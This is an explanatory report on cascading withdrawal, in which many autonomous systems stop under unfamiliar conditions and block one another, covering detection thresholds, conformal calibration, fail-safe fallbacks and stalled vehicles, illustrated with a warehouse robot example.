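# Cascading withdrawal: what happens when many autonomous AI systems stop acting in unfamiliar conditions

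## What it means for an AI system to withdraw, and how withdrawal can spread

Cascading withdrawal is one way a group of autonomous systems can fail. One system meets conditions that its training did not cover and stops, as its designers intended. This makes conditions worse for other systems, and some of them stop too. A single stop is usually harmless and often wise. Problems arise when many systems stop at once, or when the stopped systems block others or were doing work that others relied on.

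A small invented example illustrates most of the ideas. Ten robots carry goods through a warehouse, and their routes all run along one corridor too narrow for overtaking. One human helper can look through any robot's camera and tell it whether to go on. The robots steer by camera, and their developers trained the vision software on pictures of a brightly lit building. One evening the main lights fail, leaving only the dim emergency lamps.

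Each robot is an *agent*, a system that observes its surroundings and acts without a human approving each step. The dark corridor is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions the developers trained or tested the system on and those it now meets. The software gives every camera image an uncertainty score, and the robot breaks off its trip when the score exceeds the *trigger threshold*, say 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Breaking off normal activity because conditions look unfamiliar or unsafe is *withdrawal*. Whatever the robot does instead is its *fallback*, which here means braking and sending the helper a request. If the emergency lamps gave enough light to drive by, the withdrawal was a *false alarm*.

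*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the more exact statistical meaning of distribution shift: a model learns from pairs of inputs *x* and correct answers *y* that come from one probability distribution, then has to work on pairs that come from another. In the warehouse, the chance of seeing a given image, p(x), has changed, but the correct reading of that image, p(y | x), has not. This is called "covariate shift", and the paper's example is a delivery drone whose vision model learned from daytime pictures and then flies at night. The paper also warns that researchers have no agreed definition of out-of-distribution data, and that a model can go wrong on a rare input even when the two distributions match, because its training set held too few such cases. A robot may therefore withdraw even when the distribution has not shifted.

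The word "agent" is broad. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) identify agents by a repeated loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. They write about agents that run on large language models, but acknowledge that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation also have such a loop. The evidence on withdrawal is similarly varied, coming from robotics, road traffic, finance, power engineering, computing services and research on language models. Much of it concerns simulations, or automation that follows fixed rules rather than learned behaviour. Evidence from fixed-rule machines can show how a stop spreads from one machine to the next, but not how often a learned system will misjudge its surroundings and stop in the first place.

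Direct evidence about groups of AI systems is thin for two reasons, both noted in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Developers build and test AI systems in isolation, and groups of advanced agents were at the time still rare outside tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses. Such groups are becoming less rare, and by August 2026 Reid and colleagues described organisations running language-model agents on documents, customer queries and production code.

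### The forms a withdrawal can take

Stopping in place is the simplest form of withdrawal, and the one most likely to leave a robot in somebody's way. A robot with a little more software might first drive to a parking bay, though that means travelling some metres further in the conditions that triggered the withdrawal. In automated driving, the stable stopped state at the end of such a manoeuvre is called the *minimal risk condition*.

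Other fallbacks pass control to something else. The robot can hand over to the human helper, if the helper is free, or to a simpler controller, such as one that ignores the camera and slowly follows a magnetic strip in the floor. A robot can go further and disconnect from the fleet's network. It then receives no orders and reports no position, so the planning software has to work around it. Power equipment and computing services mostly withdraw this way. *Abstention* is a narrower form, withdrawal from a single task or decision. For example, the robot keeps driving but leaves behind a crate that its software cannot identify. Sinha and colleagues propose the same for household robots, which could leave an unfamiliar object alone rather than risk dropping and damaging it.

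Each of these is still an action. Sinha and colleagues argue that a robot must always choose some action, even when a monitor flags its perception as unreliable, and that the action it chooses can itself be hazardous. For example, a drone with a failing obstacle detector should perhaps land, but not on a busy road.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational

Many machines are designed to stop mostly because stopping works in factories, where much of safety engineering developed. *Fault tolerance*, a page from the safety-control maker Pilz, gives the standard reasoning that all hazardous movement ceases without power, so designers of machinery control systems treat the absence of power as the safe state. According to IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems*, fail-safe behaviour is a central requirement of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, and of the standards derived from it for road vehicles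 and railways. At the stricter levels, designers must prove that the system will reach a safe state within a set time after it detects a fault. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen, 2026) notes that European standards also require an emergency stop function on every driverless industrial truck.

Stopping also appeals to cautious designers because one behaviour covers every fault, including those nobody foresaw, and an engineer can test it without knowing what will go wrong.

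It only works where a safe stopped state exists. An aeroplane's flight computer has none at ten thousand metres, so it has to keep going. Engineers call the first sort of system *fail-safe* and the second *fail-operational*, but they have used both words loosely. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, went through the automotive literature, found overlapping and partly contradictory meanings, and proposed a stricter scheme. A safe state, for them, is one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". For any combination of faults *f* they give the system a score o(f):

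- o(f) = 1 if it is in a safe state and still provides its function;
- o(f) = 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides its function;
- o(f) = −1 otherwise.

A system that scores 0 is fail-safe if it stops functioning and moves to a well-defined condition. A system that scores 1 is fail-operational if it performs at least as well as a fault-free system should, and fail-degraded if it performs worse, like a car engine in limp-home mode. Under the older definitions of computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, which Stolte and colleagues cite, a fail-operational system only has to maintain a minimal level of service. Kopetz's version is more useful for a fleet of robots, because people waiting for goods can usually accept slow deliveries, but not a complete stop.

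The scheme also shows that nobody can tell whether a stopped state is safe by looking at one system alone, which matters a great deal when there are many agents. Stolte and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose steering has two electric motors. Motor A develops a fault and goes limp, as its designers intended, so motor A is fail-safe. Whether the car can still steer depends on whether motor B is strong enough to steer it alone. If one fault makes both motors go limp, the car has no steering even though each motor has behaved as designed. Stolte and colleagues make a similar point about whole vehicles, noting that a minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe and that other road users may have to adapt to a car that has pulled over.

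The same holds in the warehouse. A robot that stops in an empty hall is in a safe state. If it stops in the only corridor, it still hurts nobody, but the warehouse may stop delivering, so making all ten robots fail-safe does not make the fleet fail-operational.

Engineers of ordinary machinery have begun to relax the old default of cutting power when a fault occurs, for related reasons. Pilz calls it an outdated dogma that removing power is the only response to a fault, since plants need to keep running and a hard stop can itself create hazards. ZVEI, a German industry association, has described running for a limited time in a degraded condition as a complement to cutting the power, while noting that no standard yet covered it.

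### Three ways to stop ten robots

Suppose first that the lights fail in the whole building. Every camera image goes dark in the same second, every uncertainty score passes 0.7, and ten robots brake. This is a *common-cause stop*, in which the same outside condition triggers each robot separately and no robot's stop influences another's. Identical software makes such an event more likely, because robots with the same vision model and threshold have the same blind spots. Reid and colleagues call this a model monoculture. They use the term "destabilising dynamics" for what happens when many agents respond to one signal at the same moment, and they include synchronised withdrawal as an example.

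Suppose instead that a single lamp fails, halfway down the corridor. Two robots enter the dark stretch and stop. The other eight have good light, but five of them need the corridor and stop behind the first two. Those five have made *knock-on stops*, meaning that they stopped because another agent's withdrawal changed their conditions. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Zahrádka, Mužíková and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism in warehouse fleets that follow a central plan, a form of ordinary automation. The plan fixes the order in which robots pass each crossing, and a robot may not enter until the one before it has left. If one robot is late, the next is late too, and so is any robot due to follow that second robot at another crossing. In extreme cases, according to the paper, one delayed action holds up the entire fleet.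 The paper's control method guarantees that robots won't collide or deadlock however long a delay lasts, provided that it ends. The guarantee doesn't cover a robot that has withdrawn and is waiting for help that never comes.

Stopped robots can cause others to stop even without blocking a corridor. If the planning software gives the jobs of two stopped robots to the other eight, those eight drive further and drain their batteries sooner, and some may drop out to recharge just when the fleet is short. Emergency-stop rules can also spread a stop. Ogorelysheva and colleagues describe fleets in which one faulty robot or fallen object triggers an emergency stop for every vehicle, however far away. In their simulation of 15 rule-following vehicles, stopping the whole fleet lost about 175 transport jobs, while closing off only the affected patch of floor and giving up the vehicles whose routes led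 into it lost 10 to 16. The gap is so wide partly because the simulated fleet never restarts after an emergency stop. A warehouse that got moving again in ten minutes would lose far fewer jobs, but stopping the whole fleet would almost certainly still lose more than closing off the affected area.

The third way withdrawal can spread is through the human operator who helps the robots. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) observe in *Scaled Autonomy* that an operator can steer only one robot at a time and, as the fleet grows, loses track of which robot needs help most. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, Raeissi and Farinelli (2018) studied the queue of robots waiting for help, using a simulation of boats that monitor water. They note that the queue may grow without limit if every boat stays in it until the operator has dealt with that boat.

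Suppose each of the ten warehouse robots needs help after every 30 minutes of work, and each request takes a helper 5 minutes. If every robot had its own helper, it would stand still for 5 minutes in every 35, so on average between one and two of the ten would be idle. A single shared helper can answer at most 12 requests an hour. Each working robot sends two an hour, so the helper can keep no more than six working. At least four stand idle, because robots must also wait while the helper deals with others. If the light gets worse and requests come every 15 minutes, two or three robots would be idle on average with a helper each, and at least seven with one shared helper.

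### What amplifies a disturbance, and what to do about it

To see whether a disturbance has grown, count the robots that it would have stopped if each had been alone in the building with a helper to itself, and compare that with the number that did stop. When all the lights fail, both numbers are ten. A common cause can be enormous, but on its own it stops only the agents it reaches. When one lamp fails, the numbers are two and seven. That is a *cascade*: knock-on stops have made the total larger than the first disturbance alone would have. An exhausted helper has the same effect, mainly by turning short stops into long ones. Blocking and queueing can both feed on themselves, because each new stop lengthens the line in the corridor or at the desk, and a common cause has no such loop. (Models of how stopping spreads put this growth into formulas.)

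The remedy depends on which of these is happening. If the robots stop from a common cause, it helps to make them less alike, for example by fitting laser scanners to some of them, or to make the condition less strange, by adding dark pictures to the training set or giving the lights a backup supply. None of that would free the five robots stuck behind the broken lamp, which can see but are blocked by the two in front. They need a parking bay for those two, or a change in the order of passing. In *Receding Horizon Re-ordering of Multi-Agent Execution Schedules*, Berndt, van Duijkeren and colleagues (2023) point out that a fixed order makes robots wait for one that is badly delayed, while robots that ignore the order can block each other permanently. Their software changes the order only in ways that cannot produce a deadlock, and in simulations it cut average route times by up to 25 per cent.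 It could not help in a single-file corridor, where the robots cannot change order.

Adding helpers, reducing false alarms, or reducing requests can relieve an overloaded helper. Raeissi and Farinelli tried reducing requests. They start from a classic queueing rule, under which a customer joins only if the reward for being served outweighs the expected wait, and let each simulated boat learn when to join the queue and when to carry on unaided. Total idle time fell by as much as 68 per cent compared with a first-come, first-served queue. But discouraging requests can cause the failures that withdrawal is meant to prevent. In their model, a boat that carries on unaided fails nine times in ten when its battery is low and two times in ten when it is about to lose its connection, and a failed boat takes up more of the operator's time than one that asked early.

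Real events tend to mix the three, as when robotaxis stopped across San Francisco during a power cut. In the warehouse, the full blackout is a common cause that stops all ten robots, and their requests reach the helper together. Suppose all ten are in the corridor and the robot at the head of the line is last in the helper's queue. The helper clears the other nine, at 5 minutes each, but none can move because the robot at the head still blocks the way. The corridor opens only after 50 minutes. If the helper had started with that robot, the first delivery would have been on its way after 5 minutes.

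## How an agent detects unfamiliar conditions and decides to stop

Each warehouse robot stopped because its uncertainty score passed 0.7. Most agents that can withdraw work in roughly this way, whether they drive, answer questions or run part of a power network, though the score may instead measure how unusual an input looks. After switching to its fallback, the agent returns to normal operation when the score falls or a person clears it to continue.

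A published false-alarm rate means little unless the reader knows whether it is per image, per task or per day. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops a robot on 1 per cent of images. If those errors were independent, a robot that takes 100 images per trip would stop unnecessarily on 63 per cent of its trips. Consecutive images look alike, so the real figure would be lower, though probably still well above 1 per cent. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which concerns monitors for two-armed robots, avoids this problem by smoothing the scores, taking the highest one in each run and setting the threshold based on those peaks.

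### Where to put the threshold

The standard rule for deciding when to stop comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. An agent should decline to act whenever the expected loss from acting is higher than the loss from declining. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) set out the general rule, now called Chow's rule.

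Suppose a wrong action incurs a loss of 1 and declining to act incurs a loss of 0.1. An agent that is right with probability *p* has an expected loss of 1 − *p* from acting, so it should act only when it is at least 90 per cent confident. Over a hundred decisions at 95 per cent confidence, the expected loss is about 5 from acting and 10 from declining. At 80 per cent confidence, the loss from acting rises to about 20, while the loss from declining is still 10. If the designers think the loss from declining is only 0.02, the agent will decline whenever its confidence is below 98 per cent.

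*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the agent only needs to know whether its chance of being right is above the threshold for acting, not the exact chance. But the rule assumes that the agent's confidence estimate is reliable, which is hardest to ensure in unfamiliar conditions. It also assumes that someone has set the penalty for stopping correctly. A penalty set for one agent usually leaves out the effect on the agents stuck behind it, so designers of whole fleets have to add that.

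### Coverage and selective risk

Engineers use two numbers to describe an agent that can decline to act. *Coverage* is the share of inputs on which it acts. *Selective risk* is its average loss on those inputs, which equals its error rate on them if every error counts as a loss of 1. If a robot acts on 800 crates out of 1,000 and mishandles 40 of them, its coverage is 80 per cent and its selective risk is 5 per cent.

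A designer who can't set a penalty for declining may prefer to set a maximum risk or a minimum coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three approaches lead to the same kind of policy, which ranks inputs by expected loss and declines those above a threshold. So the score only needs to rank inputs correctly, and the designer can choose the threshold after training.

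Moving the threshold traces out a risk-coverage curve, which plots the share of answers that are wrong against the share of questions answered. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) reports results for a language model trained on one set of reading questions and tested on a mixture, half from that set and half from other sources. When the model answered everything, it was right about 60 per cent of the time. To be right on 80 per cent of the questions it answered, it could answer only 48 per cent of them, and to reach 90 per cent it could answer only 21 per cent. With a perfect confidence score, the model would have declined only questions it would have got wrong, and it could have answered 75 per cent of the questions at 80 per cent accuracy.

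Much of that gap came from the unfamiliar questions. When the model gave its best answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80 per cent of the time on familiar questions and 45 per cent of the time on unfamiliar ones. With the same threshold for both, the model therefore declined too few of the unfamiliar questions. Kamath and colleagues trained a second, small model to predict the first one's errors, using some questions from a third source. This raised coverage to 56 per cent at the same accuracy. They say nobody had previously studied selective answering under distribution shift in language processing.

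### What the detectors measure

Kamath and colleagues started with a score from the simplest family of detectors, which use the model's own confidence. A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and the monitor treats a low top probability as a warning. Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data, or how much several models disagree about it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that all of these detectors measure something that often accompanies unfamiliarity rather than unfamiliarity itself.

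Low confidence means that none of the answers a model has learned clearly fits best. This also happens with ordinary inputs, such as a photograph that shows two objects, so it causes false alarms. Unfamiliar inputs, meanwhile, may not lower confidence at all. A model trained only on cats and dogs can label an aeroplane as one of them with high confidence. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with thresholds set to accept 95 per cent of ordinary images. On average, the thresholds on confidence scores also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that the risk-coverage curve fell further short of the ideal as the shift in the data grew.

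Distance detectors compare the model's internal description of an input with its descriptions of the training data. A common version measures the distance to the centre of the nearest class, adjusted for how widely that class spreads. It can only use features that the model has learned. Li and colleagues trained a model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, which it described much as it described cats. The distance score managed an AUROC of 0.537. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

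Distance can also be large when nothing is wrong. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route a customer's message. Distance alone scored 0.54 at identifying one model's errors and 0.50 at identifying another's.

The third family is the ensemble, in which developers train several models separately and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the training data did not determine the answer. This is closer to what is needed. But Li and colleagues object that the models agree more as their training data grows, even on inputs unlike any in that data, which weakens the warning.

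None of these scores comes with a guarantee of its own. Even a score that tracks errors well on test data may order inputs badly after a shift. (Developers can also train a language model to decline by itself, which brings its own problems.)

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal methods set the threshold to guarantee a chosen false-alarm rate, and they work with any score. Suppose developers keep 999 successful runs out of training, record the peak score of each, and set the threshold at the 990th lowest. If the next successful run comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the joint ranking. Only 10 of those places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 per cent. This holds even if the scores don't follow a bell curve or the model is poor. A useless score would have the same false-alarm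 rate, though it would catch few real failures.

It needs the new run to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning nobody could tell from the scores which run came last. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) proves its limit on false alarms only for runs from the same distribution as the calibration runs. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps the same threshold in shifted conditions but does not claim the guarantee there. *Foundational World Models* lists what breaks exchangeability in practice, including worn hardware, drifting sensors, changes in operators' habits, and the similarity between one moment and the next.

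Other conformal methods limit expected loss instead of false alarms. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes one that works for many kinds of loss, but again only if the data are exchangeable. Saeed and colleagues use a related procedure to certify that the error rate among answered inputs stays below a target, but they state that no such guarantee is possible for shifts nobody has seen.

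*Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes one way to get a guarantee under any shift in conditions. In this framework, called PQ learning, a system must make few errors on the new data and rarely decline on the old data. Nothing limits how often it declines on the new data, so it can meet both requirements by withdrawing from almost everything once conditions change. That may be acceptable for a single system, but a thousand such systems could all stop on the same day without violating any of their guarantees.

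### A controller that hands over to an optimiser

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, describes a controller that carries out this whole process. It runs in simulation on two local electricity networks, the more demanding of which has 907 connection points. At each hourly step of a simulated day, a policy trained by trial and error uses voltages, battery levels and forecasts to propose settings for the generators, batteries and other equipment.

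The score comes from an ensemble. Several neural networks, six in the main setting, each predict a full range of possible long-run results for the proposed settings. The software runs each network several times with some of its connections switched off at random, which gives *B* predictions in all. It averages them and measures how far each lies from the average:

score = (1/*B*) × Σ (distance from prediction *b* to the average prediction)²

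If one prediction puts the cost at 10 and another at 30, the average is 20. Each prediction is 10 away from it, and squaring that distance gives a score of 100. If both predictions give the same range of 10 to 30, the cost is still uncertain but the score is zero. Zhang treats this uncertainty as the normal risk of weather and prices, and it does not trigger the fallback.

Zhang sets the threshold from bad cases, whereas the conformal thresholds above come from good ones. The bad cases are situations held out of training in which the policy does much worse than a reference policy, and the threshold is a low quantile of their scores. With a tolerance of 0.10 and 200 bad cases, the threshold would be about the 20th-lowest score, so about 180 of the cases would trigger a handover. This limits the share of bad cases that the monitor misses, but not how often the controller hands over when the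 policy would have coped. The limit on misses holds only for situations like the synthetic load surges, price spikes and solar failures that Zhang used for calibration.

If the score reaches the threshold, an optimiser takes over. It solves a simplified mathematical model of the network for that step and returns settings that keep the network within its limits. The software computes a new score at the next step, and the learned policy takes back control as soon as the score is low enough. The withdrawal causes little disruption because the network always has a controller and nobody has to approve the switch back.

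With a tolerance of 0.10, the controller used the fallback in 75.8 per cent of the test episodes, which removed 94 per cent of the excess constraint violations in critical situations. With a tolerance of 0.20, it used the fallback in 61.5 per cent of episodes and removed 88 per cent of the excess violations. Such frequent use is acceptable because the fallback is an optimiser that does the same job, whereas a fleet of robots that parked in three out of four episodes would be useless.

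Zhang also compared the ensemble score with four detectors based on distance or density. All five separated unfamiliar episodes from ordinary ones about equally well, with an AUROC between roughly 0.97 and 0.99, but only the ensemble score tended to be higher when the agent performed worse. Its correlation with lost reward was 0.61, while the correlations for the other four were slightly negative.

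### Why an ordinary-day threshold holds only on ordinary days

The false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold is the share of harmless inputs that score above it, so the rate depends on the inputs as much as on the software. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) notes that, for classifiers that separate benign traffic from harmful traffic, the real false-alarm rate changes at every threshold when legitimate users change their behaviour, whatever the calibration method.

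Suppose the warehouse company now runs 1,000 robots, all with the same software and the same threshold of 0.7. On ordinary evenings their scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.10. About 1 per cent of the scores exceed 0.7, so about 10 robots stop at any one check. Then the company fits dimmer lamps in all its buildings. The robots can still steer, but every image looks a little less like the training pictures. If the average score rises to 0.57, about 100 robots stop. If it rises to 0.675, about 400 stop, even though their software and threshold are unchanged.

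The increase is so steep because the designers put the threshold out in the thin tail of the curve, where a small move of the whole curve brings in a lot of robots. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies the stops by about nine. The timing changes too. Ten stops on an ordinary evening are probably scattered and unrelated, while the 400 come together from one cause. (How closely the robots' detectors agree then matters a great deal, and the mathematical models treat it separately.)

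Saeed and colleagues measured something close to this in language models. They used ordinary data to certify a threshold for answering, aiming for errors in at most 10 per cent of answered inputs. With that threshold unchanged, the larger of the two models they tested this way declined 7.1 per cent of ordinary inputs and 39.6 per cent of shifted ones, averaged over nine kinds of shift.

Some of the extra caution was justified, since the model did get worse. But its best guess was still right on about 80 per cent of the shifted inputs. Even if every answer it gave was correct, it would also have been right on about half of the inputs it declined. Even with this caution, the error rate exceeded 10 per cent in 6 of 27 tests, although the average, 6.2 per cent, was within the target.

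Robot monitors show the same drift on a smaller scale. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that watch a robot arm and raise an alarm when a task looks likely to fail. In simulations with changed lighting, objects, cameras and wear, a published monitor with a fixed threshold and a 10 per cent target gave false alarms in 8 to 23 per cent of successful runs, depending on the set of tasks. For image classifiers, *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) found that mild changes in brightness and contrast barely changed a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, while heavy noise and pixelation raised it. Resetting the threshold on harmless images of the new kind brought the rate back to between 4.5 and 5.4 per cent, but somebody has to collect those images first, so this remedy isn't available when conditions first change.

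Changing the threshold can't fix a score that no longer ranks inputs correctly. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms in which the task or the robot's software changed without notice. When a monitor fitted to the old task was used to rank failures above successes, its AUROC fell from 0.62 before the change to 0.54 after it, which is close to chance.

### Thresholds that move, and the return to normal

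One response is to let the threshold adjust itself. The software raises it a little after every alarm and lowers it by a much smaller amount after every decision without one, so the alarm rate eventually settles at the target. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) confirms that this works under any shift, even an adversarial one, and calculates how many extra alarms occur along the way. If scores rise permanently by an amount δ and the step size is η, the monitor raises about δ/η extra alarms before the threshold catches up. In the warehouse, with a rise of 0.205 and a step of 0.01, each robot would stop about 20 extra times before its threshold adjusted to the new lamps, or some 20,000 times across the fleet. But the thresholds would adjust to a slowly failing camera in the same way, and the alarm rate would appear to be on target throughout.

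Jadhav and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the threshold only after successful runs, because an alarm can be false only if the run succeeds. On the tasks they used for development, this kept false alarms at 8.2 per cent and caught 94 per cent of failures. When they adjusted the threshold after every run instead, correct alarms also raised it, and the monitor caught only 29 per cent. Even with adjustments only after successful runs, false alarms were between 19 and 37 per cent when lighting and objects changed together. The method also requires the outcome of each run, which was available because their monitor only watches the robot. If an alarm stopped the robot, there would be no way to tell whether the run would have succeeded, and so whether the alarm was false.

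Withdrawal can prolong itself in another way. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that look after industrial machines. The monitor compares each new stretch of sensor data with a history, and adds the stretch to that history only if it passes. After a rejection the history is out of date, so the next stretch looks stranger and may fail too. With thresholds set for single stretches, false alarms exceeded the 5 per cent target. Setting thresholds on whole sequences reduced false alarms to between 2.1 and 3.4 per cent, as long as the machines behaved like those in the calibration set. When calibration used smooth wear but the real machines switched between regimes, the false-alarm rate reached 6.1 per cent in one test.

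A monitor that reacts to novelty alone may keep reacting indefinitely after a harmless change, because the new conditions still differ from the original ones. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) tested a monitor that requests a check whenever inputs look different. After a harmless shift, it kept requesting checks for almost every case. A variant that accepted the new conditions as normal after enough clean checks eventually requested them in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, and it raised alarms on harmful shifts at exactly the same times as the original. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) similarly uses a monitor that raises an alarm only when the model's losses rise too far above their usual level.

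Either approach takes time to gather evidence. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), detectors that monitored a stream of scores eventually detected every shift, after about 40 to 46 inputs on average and 94 in the slowest combination. A fleet that pooled its scores could collect that many in a second. A single robot halted under a dim lamp can't, because it checks the same stretch of corridor each time and gets the same score. It will stay there until the light changes or somebody clears it to move.

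## Robots and vehicles that stop in the way of others

A warehouse robot can withdraw by braking, because it moves at walking pace on a flat floor. Faster machines, and anything that flies, must first get to a place where they can stay. Their fallback consists of a trigger, a manoeuvre and a final state. For a delivery drone, the trigger might be a failing obstacle detector, the manoeuvre a descent using the remaining sensors, and the final state sitting in a field with the rotors off. Each part can fail even when the others succeed, so a drone that detects the fault in time and lands gently can still block a tractor.

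### Where a vehicle may stop

The terms for such stops are most developed for road vehicles. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes two kinds of event that can lead to a stop. Either a fault prevents the system from driving reliably, or the vehicle leaves its operational design domain, which is the range of roads, weather and other conditions its developers designed it for. The final state is the minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over and bring the vehicle to that state if necessary, while at level 4 the driving system must be able to do so alone.

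In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) list nearly 30 reasons why a private automated car might need to stop in this way. Only some involve unfamiliar conditions. Others include a failed power supply, a lost radio connection and a passenger who interferes with the driving.

The standard is much less strict about where the vehicle ends up. Depending on the fault and the circumstances, the vehicle may drive back to its depot, pull out of traffic, or stop in its current path. In a 2022 essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued that the definition should set a minimum. He proposed splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best state the vehicle can reach given everything that is wrong with it, including faults in the driving system. The *expected* condition is the state it should reach given the road and the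 rest of the vehicle, with no allowance for the driving system's own limits. The expected condition would be outside active traffic lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle made that impossible.

If the driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, no driver could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is all anyone could expect. If hitting a deer destroys the sensors, stopping in the lane may also be the best the car can do. But in that case the car still runs and the shoulder is free, so on Smith's account the driving system has failed, even if its designers are not to blame.

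Smith mainly argues that without a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition, the levels of automation can't be told apart. If the condition is whatever state a system can achieve, then any system that reliably stops achieves it and counts as level 4. The textbook level 3 car, which halts in its lane when the driver doesn't take over, would move up a level because its designers gave it no better fallback. This seems right, though Smith admits that it is hard to separate the driving system from the rest of the vehicle, since a part such as a brake actuator could belong to either.

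A minimum standard matters most for vehicles that pause in traffic while they wait for remote assistance. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a system that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not is arguably level 3 automation. But a minimum standard for each vehicle doesn't determine what happens when many withdraw together, since a shoulder with room for one car may not have room for twenty.

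SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to revise draft United Nations rules, notes that the rules do not define an unsafe stop location. They also do not require a report when a vehicle reaches the required "mitigated" risk condition in such a place.

Other road users cannot always adapt to a stopped machine. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public incidents of this kind. In one from 2025, a delivery robot hesitated while crossing a road, which may have kept it out of a collision but held up a fire engine.

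### Keeping a safe stop within reach

A fallback is only useful if the machine can still carry it out when the trigger comes. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs two controllers. One is too complex to verify and runs the machine in normal operation, while a simpler one that engineers can prove safe stands by. A monitor keeps checking whether the simple controller could still recover the machine one step from now. If it could not, the monitor switches to the simple controller immediately, while recovery is still possible.

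A cart travelling at its top speed of 10 metres per second, and able to brake at 5 metres per second squared, needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the cart can travel up to another metre between checks, so the simple controller must take over once an obstacle is within 11 metres. While every obstacle is farther away than that, no mistake by the complex controller can cause a collision. The controller in Zhang's simulated electricity networks similarly hands over to an optimiser, but it switches when an uncertainty score is high, and nobody has proved that the optimiser can always recover.

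This calculation treats other agents as part of the surroundings, and the proof is only as reliable as the engineers' model of how they move. Eleven metres is enough to stop before a wall, but not if another cart pulls out six metres ahead and stops.

The simple controller also has to know where the machine is. If both controllers rely on the same failed camera software, switching between them achieves nothing. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, designed a planner for this case. They assume that a few basic measurements, such as those from a motion sensor, stay accurate when the learned vision system fails. They then look for a *recovery set*, a group of safe states that the robot can stay within using only those measurements. A set R qualifies if there is a control rule π such that

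f(x, π(y), w) is in R for every x in R and every w in W.

Here x is the robot's state, y is the basic measurement in that state, w is a disturbance from a known range W, and f gives the next state. For a drone, the states with zero height and zero speed form a recovery set, and the rule is to leave the motors off, which the drone can do without vision.

At every step, the planner computes a working plan, which uses the cameras to do the task, and an escape plan, which reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps without using the cameras. The planner changes the working plan only as much as needed to ensure that an escape plan always exists. The drone might therefore take a slightly longer route to stay within reach of open fields. If a monitor with a conformal threshold flags the vision as unreliable, the drone switches to the escape plan. Over a run of limited length, the robot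 stays within all its limits with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designers choose δ.

The designers must also decide how much vision error counts as normal. If they tolerate more error, the robot will withdraw less often, but it has to move more cautiously all the time.

The main test used a simulated aircraft that taxis down a runway, steering by camera. Its vision network was trained on data from clear mornings. When rain began after 20 seconds, the position estimates immediately got worse, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs without the safeguard. With the safeguard, Sinha and colleagues could guarantee safety with few false alarms, using far fewer examples than they had needed to train the network.

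They do not assume that a safe fallback always exists, as many earlier designs do, but they still plan for one robot. Other agents can enter the mathematics only as disturbances within W or as limits fixed in advance. If two drones count on the same small field, each has a valid escape plan until the other one lands. A storm that blinds both drones would send them there at the same time. (Engineers can also design such safeguards jointly for several agents.)

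### The freezing robot

A robot can also stop even when its sensors work and a safe route exists. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this *freezing robot problem* in 2010. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes needless evasive moves.

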